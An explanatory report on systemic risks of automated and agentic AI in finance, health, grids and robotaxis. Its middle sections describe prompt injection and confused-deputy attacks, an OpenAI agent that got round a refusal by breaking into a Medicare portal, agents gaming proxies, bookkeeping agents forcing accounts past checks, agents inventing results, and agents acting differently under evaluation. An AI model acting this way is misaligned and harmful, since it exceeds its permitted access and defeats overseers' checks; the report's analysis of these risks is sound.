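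The traders reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, prices revealed whether a rival had placed a large order. The traders learned to keep their own orders small until the price indicated that a rival had placed a large one, and then to trade aggressively for a while. This works like a threat, though no one programmed it.

When there was a lot of random trading, the traders could not infer a rival's order from the price, and they kept their orders small because they shared a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a small order always earns 1, while a large one either earns 4 or loses 1.5, with equal probability. The large order earns more on average, 1.25. But a learner whose first few large orders lose money underestimates their value and seldom tries another, so it never discovers its mistake. The flaw reduces the learner's profit, but if its rivals share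 it, they all keep placing small orders and their profits stay high.

It is unclear how far this applies to real markets. The simulated traders all used the same kind of algorithm, the market's rules never changed, and the traders had an enormous number of rounds to learn. Real markets change constantly, new firms enter, and few firms would let a program experiment with their money for that long. However, a firm can train its agents in a simulator, where rounds cost almost nothing. Outside finance, economists who studied German petrol stations found that when pricing software became available from 2017, profit margins in places with two stations rose only where both had adopted it. This fits learned coordination, though the researchers had to infer from changes in stations' pricing which ones used the software.

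Regulators are taking the possibility seriously. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that trading algorithms might learn the value of amplifying a shock (Regulation Tomorrow, *boe speech monsters in the deep*, 2024). In November 2026 he said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Such collusion will be hard to address under competition law, which usually requires an agreement, because the agents in the simulation made none.

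### Failures that cross from one sector to another

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Automatic equipment tried several times to bring the line back into service, and the voltage dipped briefly six times in 82 seconds. At many of the data centres, back-up systems counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the buildings to their own batteries and generators until staff reconnected them by hand.

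About 60 data centres disconnected from the grid almost together, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets the continent's grid standards, reviewed the event in January 2025. A sudden loss of demand unbalances the grid, as the loss of a power station does, but is a less familiar danger. Nobody lost power in this event, but voltage rose and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it.

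These back-up systems followed fixed rules, and all of them worked. A single data centre can sensibly leave an unsteady grid without harming anyone, but the grid's planners had not allowed for so many large customers applying the same rule to the same six dips. In the formula, *r* was close to 1 for the buildings with that rule. Testing any one building would have shown only that its computers stayed on.

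On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco spread from the grid to transport. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they could also request confirmation from a remote employee that it was safe to go. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage had caused a spike in these requests. Some cars blocked traffic while they waited for an answer. The company suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. It then began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

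A remote team can be large enough for every ordinary day and still fail when many cars need help at once. As a rough example, imagine 800 cars and 20 employees who each answer a question in 20 seconds, so the team can answer 60 a minute. If each car asks one question an hour at random times, about 13 questions arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If all 800 ask at once, the last car waits more than 13 minutes. The human check makes each car safer, but it also makes all the cars depend on the same team. During a power cut, cars that block the road while waiting can delay the repair crews.

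### Would AI traders herd?

The Bank of England has spent much of 2026 examining whether agents built on language models would all buy or sell at the same time. The problem mostly doesn't exist yet, because firms rarely let AI make trading decisions by itself. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the Bank expected the risk to grow, possibly quickly, and noted that a firm deciding whether to deploy an agent may ignore the externality of making the market more prone to sharp moves.

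Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. Breeden's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), described work with other central banks to simulate trading agents and find out when they herd. This work became public in June as *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), owned by central banks, runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put portfolio managers built on language models in a simulated market, alongside others that follow fixed rules, and look for the conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. It had published no results when it was announced, and a simulation would in any case reveal little about how a firm's own, privately adapted agents behave.

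Some experiments suggest that language models would steady a market. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment with four language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals, and averaged the results. Participants traded an asset of unknown value. Each received a private clue about the value and could see earlier trades. Herding meant ignoring the clue and following the others.

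| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the private clue | 46% to 51% | 61% to 97% |
| Decisions that ignored the clue because of earlier trades | About 20% | 0% to 9% |

When the models ignored their clue, they usually traded against the crowd. Similarly, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models traded at prices closer to an asset's underlying value than people do and did not produce large bubbles.

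These results cover a narrower case than the one that worries the Bank. Each trader in the experiment had a separate clue, so relying on those clues kept their decisions different. If a thousand funds ask the same model about the same news, their "private" conclusions may be nearly identical, and they will sell together without copying one another. Hansen and Lee say they did not study this, but one of their variations suggests it could happen. When they used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions, so a shared color association was enough to mislead them. The other experiment also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's, which is reassuring only if those strategies are right.

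The best argument for automated trading is therefore that different agents would steady a market, and a calculation shows when this is true. Suppose 100 funds each sell if the price falls far enough, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.1 points. In one market every fund sells after a 5% fall, while in the other the falls that trigger sales are spread evenly between 2% and 20%.

| First fall in price | Final fall, identical limits | Final fall, varied limits |
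|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| 8% | 18.0% | 15.5% |

Variety makes small falls somewhat worse but prevents a sudden collapse at 5%. It stops helping when each sale moves the price by more than about 0.18 points, because each round of selling then triggers a bigger one and the varied market collapses too. Having some funds that buy when prices fall helps more, but this requires investors with different aims as well as different software. Gong similarly argues that the danger depends less on how capable the agents are than on how varied they are, how tightly their actions are linked and how well supervisors can observe them. He offers this as a framework and has not tested most of it.

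### Circuit breakers and kill switches

In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026) raised the idea of market-wide safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also suggested that agents' objectives could take public policy into account. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, CNA described the speech as a possible shift in the Bank's position, because it had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

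A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when prices move too far. In 2010, a five-second pause came just before the futures recovered. American share markets stopped for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020 and reopened in an orderly way each time. In January 2016, however, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors appear to have rushed to sell before the market shut, and the authorities dropped the scheme within a week, after it had closed the market twice. The two thresholds were close together, which probably made the rush worse. An automated agent that has learned from past data where the threshold lies might start selling even earlier.

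A kill switch for AI agents alone would let other trading continue, but whoever operates it would need to know which orders come from agents, and an agent's order looks much like any other. In its July report, the Bank asks whether regulators can monitor agents and intervene well enough to contain their collective behaviour. Switching off many agents at once could remove buyers as well as sellers, as happened in 2010 when firms' systems paused automatically.

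None of this would have helped in Virginia, because a grid has to balance supply and demand continuously and can't stop for five seconds or fifteen minutes as a market can. Its protection has to be in place beforehand. For data centres, that could mean staying connected through more voltage dips, or reconnecting at staggered times.

Where a pause is impossible, the alternative is a backup that is ready to take over. Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to provide another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks arranged to do under a scheme launched in 2022. This works only if the two banks don't fail for the same reason, and a stand-in that rents the same cloud service or language model could well be down at the same moment. The Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider, according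 to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

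## How language-model agents with tools go wrong

Agentic AI can fail without any other system failing, because one task may take dozens of steps and the agent can act at each one. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that this differs from making a bad prediction, because a payment instruction changes people's rights and obligations, whereas a trading signal can be wrong without moving any money.

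### One supplier payment, step by step

A hospital might use an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice arrives for £48,000 of surgical equipment, and the finance department's standing instruction is to pay valid invoices by their due dates. The language model turns this instruction into a plan: read the invoice, find the matching order, confirm that the goods arrived, check the supplier's bank details and pay. It then writes a request to use a tool, such as a search of the order database. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model uses to choose its next step. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

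Instructions, invoices and search results all reach a language model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from similar wording in an invoice. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in documents or web pages, which is known as prompt injection.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other cyber-security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The paper sorts the risks of agents into five groups, and each can affect the hospital's payment at a different point.

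| Point in the task | What can go wrong | Risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Staff set the agent's permissions | It can change suppliers' bank details as well as pay invoices | Privilege |
| Engineers connect the tools | The payment system checks the agent's authority once, at start-up | Design and configuration |
| Instruction and plan | The agent pays a doubtful invoice because its instructions stress paying on time | Behaviour |
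| Tool call and result | A second agent wrongly reports that the goods arrived, and the first accepts this | Structure |
| Next step, and any later investigation | Staff cannot establish which step led to the wrong payment | Accountability |

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can use all the agent's permissions, including those for altering contracts and approving payments. The logs record everything under the trusted agent's identity, so the activity triggers no alerts. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", a program whose authority is misused by someone who lacks it. A more capable language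 model might resist some of the attacker's requests, but the agent would still have far more access than it needed.

In the design example, an attacker compromises a customer-support agent's scheduling component, but the agent keeps relying on permission checks made at start-up. The attacker can then reach account functions that should require a new check for every request, and move on to the billing and refund agents, which are not properly separated from the support agent.

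Behavioural failures can occur without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because installing them requires a restart. Uptime is a proxy for dependable service, and here the agent improves the proxy at the expense of the service. A bad proxy causes a learned predictor to produce bad scores, but an agent can also find actions that its designers never thought to forbid. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), from a round table of European financial firms, gives a similar example in which a wealth-management agent meets a client's target return by buying assets too volatile for that client.

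In the structural example, separate agents plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks. A small flaw makes them keep revising the plan and handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of computing resources. Some then make up results, which the others accept as true. The failure spreads through the agents' messages, whereas trading agents at different firms can herd without exchanging any.

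Accountability suffers when several agents each handle a small part of approving a payment. Their logs may be very long and scattered across systems. Running the task again may not help, since an agent can act differently when given the same prompt. An investigator may therefore be unable to show whether a bad instruction, a faulty tool or one of the agents caused a wrong payment.

The agencies and EFR offer all of these as illustrations and do not claim that they happened.

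### How errors compound

If each step in a task has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting 50 steps right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. The table shows how quickly this changes with the length of the task.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
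| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To finish a 50-step task correctly 99% of the time, an agent could get only about one step in 5,000 wrong.

Real errors are rarely independent, and this can make results better or worse. If one invoice in 100 is in a format that the agent always misreads, every step on that invoice may fail while the other 99 go through, so the agent finishes 99% of its tasks. But an agent that picks the wrong supplier at step 3 may do the next 47 steps correctly for the wrong company. A speaker quoted in American Banker's *AI agents are going rogue* warned, without offering a measurement, of small mistakes amplifying one another along a chain of agents until they become a big one.

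In a 2025 experiment, Penrose, a company that sells accounting software, had language-model agents keep a real firm's books month by month. The best agents were more than 95% accurate in the first months but below 85% by the end of the year, because each month's work built on earlier mistakes. Some agents also used unrelated transactions to make the accounts balance, which got them past the automatic checks.

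### What checking and recovery change

A check after each step can greatly improve these odds. Let *r* be the chance that a step is right and *c* the share of errors that the check catches. If the agent repeats a step whenever the check catches an error, the chance *s* that the step ends up right satisfies

*s* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*cs*, so *s* = *r* / [1 − (1 − *r*)*c*].

With *r* at 99%, a check that catches half of the errors raises the success rate for 50 steps from about 60% to 78%. One that catches 90% raises it to 95%.

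This works only if a second attempt has an independent chance of succeeding. An agent that misread an invoice may misread it again, and a second copy of the same model may agree with it. EFR recommends that firms not rely on a language model's reasoning alone for such checks. In one of its examples, an attacker manipulates a customer-service agent into sending a large "refund" to an outside account. A fixed-rule program stops this by blocking any refund that goes to a different bank account or exceeds a set amount, whatever reasons the agent gives.

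The agent must also be able to undo the step or safely repeat it. If a payment tool times out, the agent may be unable to determine whether the payment went through, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. Engineers prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so the bank ignores a second request with the same reference. EFR also recommends splitting irreversible actions into two phases, so every system involved confirms it is ready before any commits.

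Good checks reduce harm more than they improve the success rate. Of 1,000 invoices that each take 50 steps at 99% reliability, about 395 will involve an error. Suppose each of these would lead to a wrong payment, and a check just before payment catches 95% of them and passes them to staff. About 20 wrong payments still go out, and staff must handle about 375 invoices. The hospital avoids most of the harm, but its agent still completes only about 60% of the invoices correctly.

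### Succeeding half the time

Headline figures about agents often refer to a 50% success rate. METR, an American research group, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the horizon was 27 minutes.

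The gap is larger than compounding errors alone would produce. If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, or about 32% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of its 50% horizon. The measured figure is much shorter, which suggests that success also depends heavily on the kind of task, and that the model fails some quite short ones.

A bank would want a success rate well above 80%. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two estimates and extending it gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%. These are extrapolations, and a few badly written test tasks could distort them. Still, they show that a 50% horizon of several hours is a poor guide to how an agent will do on work that has to be right nearly every time.

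Newer models have much longer horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only a lower bound of 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in May that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months, so the 27-minute figure is out of date too.

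METR's tasks are mostly in software and research, and many have results that a computer can score. Even for these tasks the estimates are rough, and the margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. A 50% success rate can be very useful to a programmer, who can run tests and discard the failures, but it is much less useful to someone approving payments who would have to redo the work to find out which results were right.

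### Tests on financial and clinical tasks

Tests built for particular sectors measure more directly how well agents perform in them. The Finance Agent Benchmark, published in 2025, has 537 questions of the kind financial analysts answer by searching and analysing company filings. OpenAI's o3 did best of the models originally tested, answering 46.8% correctly. In February 2026, Anthropic reported about 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is one of the safer uses of agents because an analyst can check the answers before anyone acts on them.

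τ-Banking, which researchers at the AI company Sierra and elsewhere published in 2026, is closer to full delegation. The agent serves simulated customers of a financial firm. It has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents and then make the right changes to the customer's account. The best models tested completed only about 25% of the tasks on one attempt, and their success rates fell sharply when they had to complete the same task repeatedly.

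Researchers measure this repeat reliability with pass^*k*, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of *k* attempts. If the chance of success on task *i* is *pᵢ*, then pass^*k* is the average of *pᵢᵏ* over all the tasks. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time overall can have very different scores. If the first has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is about 17%. If the second always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest, its pass^8 is 80%. An organisation can learn which tasks the second agent fails and stop giving it those tasks, but it can't do this with the first agent, which may fail on any task.

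Results from an earlier version of the test, on retail customer service in 2024, fell between the two. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the tasks on one attempt and under 25% on all eight attempts. If its failures had been purely random, it would have completed about 2% on all eight, so some tasks were reliably easier than others, but the agent was still very inconsistent.

In health care, MedAgentBench (2025) gave agents 300 tasks written by doctors, using a simulated record system with data on 100 patients. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70% of them. It completed 85% of the tasks that only required looking something up, but 54% of those that required an action such as ordering a test. Researchers later reported about 91% using GPT-4.1 with better instructions and tools. They improved their agent for tasks that were already public, so it might do less well on new ones.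 Both agents' overall scores come from one attempt at each task, so we don't know how reliably either agent would repeat its successes. With a 91% average, the chance of completing the same task correctly four times in a row could be from 69% to 91%.

Newer models would probably score higher on all of these tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which is a reason for caution about any score. None of these tests measured what happened to real customers or patients.

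### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

The best-documented real case in these sectors began with an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia, where Medicare is the universal public health insurance programme. No hospital or insurer had deployed the agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the events using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

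The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had made the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

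OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal, which normally gives researchers aggregate statistics, was separate from the main Medicare system. The demonstrated harm is therefore unauthorised access and the cost of investigating it, though much of the evidence that the harm went no further comes from OpenAI's own review.

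This was a behavioural failure, because the agent treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around. It was also a failure of privilege and design, because an agent asked to research public spending did not need to run commands on someone else's server, and nothing stopped it. The portal was an old system with a weakness that a human attacker could presumably have used.

OpenAI and the Australian government were both slow to detect the incident. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators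 would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach. In November the government accepted all the recommendations of its review, including one to require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

A hospital or agency can have this problem even if it uses no agents itself, so its risk assessment has to cover other people's agents as well as any of its own.

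### Customers' agents at American banks

American banks encounter outside agents every week, though the evidence of harm is much weaker. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an October report for the news site Axios based mainly on unnamed sources, describes many customers giving an AI agent their username and password, which breaks most banks' rules. It also describes some agents that appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

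In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said one kind of unapproved action was an agent calling a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. She said the agents were largely following instructions and were not hacking or emptying accounts. Morgan Stanley said on the record that it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. In IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, the chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab said it blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week.

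Banks also can't easily tell whether an agent has exceeded its instructions. If an agent moves £2,000 into savings, the bank can see the login and the transfer but not what the customer asked for. Several sources told Mills that banks often can't tell whether the user directed an agent's activity. Someone would have to compare the customer's instructions with the agent's own log to find out, and none of the reports describes anyone doing this. The claim that agents exceeded their instructions is therefore plausible but unproven.

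Other accounts are only warnings. One security executive asked Scripps News what would happen if an agent with a customer's login sent $100,000 to the wrong person, though no such transfer had taken place. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* raised the more specific concern that banks designed their fraud and identity checks for human customers. An agent that logs in with the right password could defeat some of those checks, and one that behaves unlike its owner could set off others by mistake.

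Several banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citi, have responded by restricting outside agents, and some have changed who bears the loss. Wells Fargo's terms have treated a transaction by an authorised agent as the customer's own since 24 November, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*. American consumer law protects people against some unauthorised transfers, so such terms may not always be enforceable. When they are, the customer pays for mistakes by software that neither the customer nor the bank can inspect, while the company that built the agent may pay nothing.

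### Restricting the task or the permissions

The six agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most of what a bank or hospital might want from an agent beyond office work. Gong argues for "bounded autonomy", which means expanding the set of actions an agent can safely take within a mandate. The two positions overlap, because the agencies also recommend starting with very limited access and extending it as evidence accumulates.

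Robinhood, an American broker, offers customers accounts for agents, with separate funds, spending limits and a kill switch. If an agent can reach only $500, and cannot borrow or draw on other accounts, it can lose at most $500, regardless of how reliable it is. This helps when test scores are uncertain and American guidance on model risk leaves out agentic AI. The limit has to apply to total spending as well as to each payment, since an agent allowed to spend $50 at a time can spend $50,000 in a thousand payments.

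Many banks are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. Schwab is building such connections. An agent with read-only access can't make a wrong transfer, but it can still disclose what it has read, and a bank can't reverse a disclosure as it sometimes can a payment.

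## Whether risk should be assessed before deployment or dealt with afterwards

A £500 spending limit on an agent caps its losses in advance. Few automated systems have such a limit, so an organisation has to choose how thoroughly to look for faults before deploying one. It could instead release the system, compensate anyone it harms and fix faults as they appear. Governments face a similar choice. They can demand evidence of safety in advance, or they can leave companies free to act and hold them liable for the harm they cause.

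### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared regulating risks in advance with holding companies liable for harm afterwards. He asked who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run. Liability works well when companies know more than the regulator, because it lets each one choose its own precautions, but it works badly when a company can't pay or expects to escape a lawsuit.

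A robotaxi company knows far more than any regulator about how its cars drive, because it holds the recordings. The maker of a diagnostic tool knows how the tool performed in trials, but each hospital knows more about its own patients. A lender knows its applicants, but it never finds out which of those it refused would have repaid. The main danger of software that controls large batteries on the grid may be how it interacts with other owners' software, which a grid planner can see better than the owner can. No operator of a single data centre in Virginia could have known that about 60 of them would disconnect together.

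Alphabet could pay for almost any single robotaxi crash, and a large bank could compensate the borrowers it wrongly refused. A start-up that sells a diagnostic tool to 300 hospitals might be unable to pay for a fault that affected all of them. A blackout can cost more than almost any company could pay. Official estimates put the cost of the 2003 blackout in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

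People hit by a robotaxi know which company to sue, but borrowers refused a loan by mistake seldom know it was a mistake, and may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Patients often can't tell a missed diagnosis from the normal course of a disease. In 1991 Localio and colleagues estimated from New York hospital records that under 2% of medical negligence led to a claim. If only 2% of victims claim, damages would have to be 50 times the harm for a hospital's expected payments to equal the harm it caused.

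The last test, administrative cost, often favours liability, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to check safe systems too. This advantage is smaller for software. A single assessment of a diagnostic tool can cover every hospital that uses the same version, and thousands of lawsuits over refused small loans would cost more than the refusals did. But frequent updates make prior assessment more expensive, since each update may need a new one.

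| System | Who knows most about the risk | Can the owner pay? | Is a lawsuit likely? | Cheaper to run | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model | Lender, in part | Usually | No | Prior assessment | Assess first |
| Diagnostic tool | Maker and hospital | Only if large or insured | Seldom | Prior assessment, if updates are rare | Mostly assess first |
| Grid controller | Grid planner | Not for a large blackout | Seldom, as many people each lose a little | Prior assessment | Assess first |
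| Robotaxi | Company | If large or insured | Yes | Unclear | Liability |

The tests measure only which approach gives companies a better incentive to be careful. The table may therefore look backwards, since a robotaxi can kill someone and a credit model can't, and compensation is no use to a person who has died. Governments can also use both approaches. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) showed that this is generally better than relying on one. Because regulators have imperfect knowledge, their rules are too weak for some companies, and liability gives those companies a reason to do more. The rules also bind companies that couldn't pay damages or don't expect a lawsuit.

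### When an assessment pays

An assessment before deployment is worth doing when

*p* × *H* × *d* > *B* + *C*.

In this rule, *p* is the chance that the system has a serious fault, *H* is the harm the fault would do, and *d* is the chance that the assessment finds the fault in time to correct it. *B* is the benefit lost by waiting, and *C* is the cost of the assessment.

Suppose *H* is £1 billion, *d* is 0.5, waiting loses £30 million and the assessment costs £5 million. If *p* is 10%, the assessment avoids £50 million of expected harm at a total cost of £35 million, so it is worth doing. If *p* is 5%, it avoids only £25 million and is not worth doing. The break-even point is 7%. With *p* at 5%, an assessment that found 80% of faults would avoid £40 million, which would justify spending up to £5 million more on it.

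If the company bears 30% of the harm, as in the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to adopt a system, an assessment at *p* = 10% saves it only £15 million, so it would skip an assessment that society would want.

A cap on losses can make a long assessment unnecessary. If 10,000 customers each give an agent an account limited to £500, the agent can lose at most £5 million. An assessment that costs £35 million in fees and delay can't be worthwhile, however likely a fault is.

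The value of *d* depends partly on how bad the system is. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations. Testing will nearly always expose a system that crashes this often, but it could easily miss a fault that appears once in a million miles.

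The rule leaves out false alarms. An assessment that wrongly rejects a sound system also costs society whatever good the system would have done.

### Systems that are hard to withdraw

The harm *H* depends on how soon the organisation can stop using the system. Suppose the £1 billion builds up at £200 million a year for five years. With *p* at 10% and *d* at 0.5, the £35 million assessment pays only if the fault would otherwise continue for more than three and a half years. An organisation that could notice the fault and switch the system off within six months would do better to start at once, without the assessment. In a blackout, however, most of the harm may occur before anyone can switch the system off.

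A system can be hard to switch off once it is in use. The British scholar David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what is wrong with it, but that by the time its faults are clear, change has become slow and expensive. A hospital that has cut its radiology posts because software reads the scans can't quickly go back to two human readers. Many hospitals were still using Epic's original sepsis model three years after its replacement came out.

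An organisation can keep the option to withdraw the new process by running the old one alongside it for a while. This uses up some of the savings but lowers *H* for faults that nobody thought to test for.

### The lives lost by waiting

Road safety provides the strongest case for early deployment, because human driving already kills so many people. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared 500 scenarios of how automated cars might arrive, spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. One policy allowed the cars into wide use once they were 10% safer than the average American driver, while stricter policies required them to be 75% or 90% safer.

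The 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the conditions that Kalra and Groves explored, and over 30 years in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes these findings from the report. The policy saved more lives partly because cars that go into use sooner can improve sooner.

A rough calculation shows why learning matters. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a figure of about 35,200 deaths on American roads in 2015. If automated cars did a fifth of the driving, they would save about 700 lives a year if they were 10% safer, and about 6,300 if they were 90% safer. Getting the safer cars one year earlier would therefore save about as many extra lives as the first cars would save in eight years.

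This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfect cars, but a much weaker one against assessing them. The model assumes that every car released is at least 10% safer than the average driver, which in reality someone has to establish first. The result also depends on the public continuing to accept the cars. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and end both programmes.

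### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without a human driver to provide real evidence about their safety. A peer-reviewed paper by the company's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million such miles. Injury-causing crashes with another vehicle at an intersection were 96% less frequent than for human drivers on similar roads, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types.

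Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. Their July 2026 preprint covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers read each company's account and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 for Waymo.

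| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo rate as a share of human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25% to 40%) |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11% to 32%) |
| Hitting the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2% to 37%) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35% to 103%) |
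| Hitting or being hit by a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38% to 369%) |

The cyclist figure is based on only three Waymo crashes, so it is very weak evidence. Waymo's overall rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and slightly above it in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

Using insurance claims avoids having to estimate which crashes would have been reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. In a more recent update that has not been peer reviewed, Waymo says its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles to June 2026.

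Part of the difference in injuries arises because many robotaxis are empty. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect for all operators. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving a human-driven one. The share was 44% when the driverless car had people inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap, although occupied trips may also take different routes at different times. Having fewer people at risk is still a benefit, unless the empty cars add enough traffic to cancel it.

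Another weakness is that the companies write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to read these accounts and compared its answers with data on which part of each car was hit. The data indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answers matched in only 7 of them. Human readers may be less easily misled by such accounts, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind.

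The sample is also too small to show anything about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but human drivers would average only about 1.1 over 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. The study excluded motorways, where Waymo did not then carry passengers without a driver. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that crash rates also leave out other harms, such as blocking emergency vehicles.

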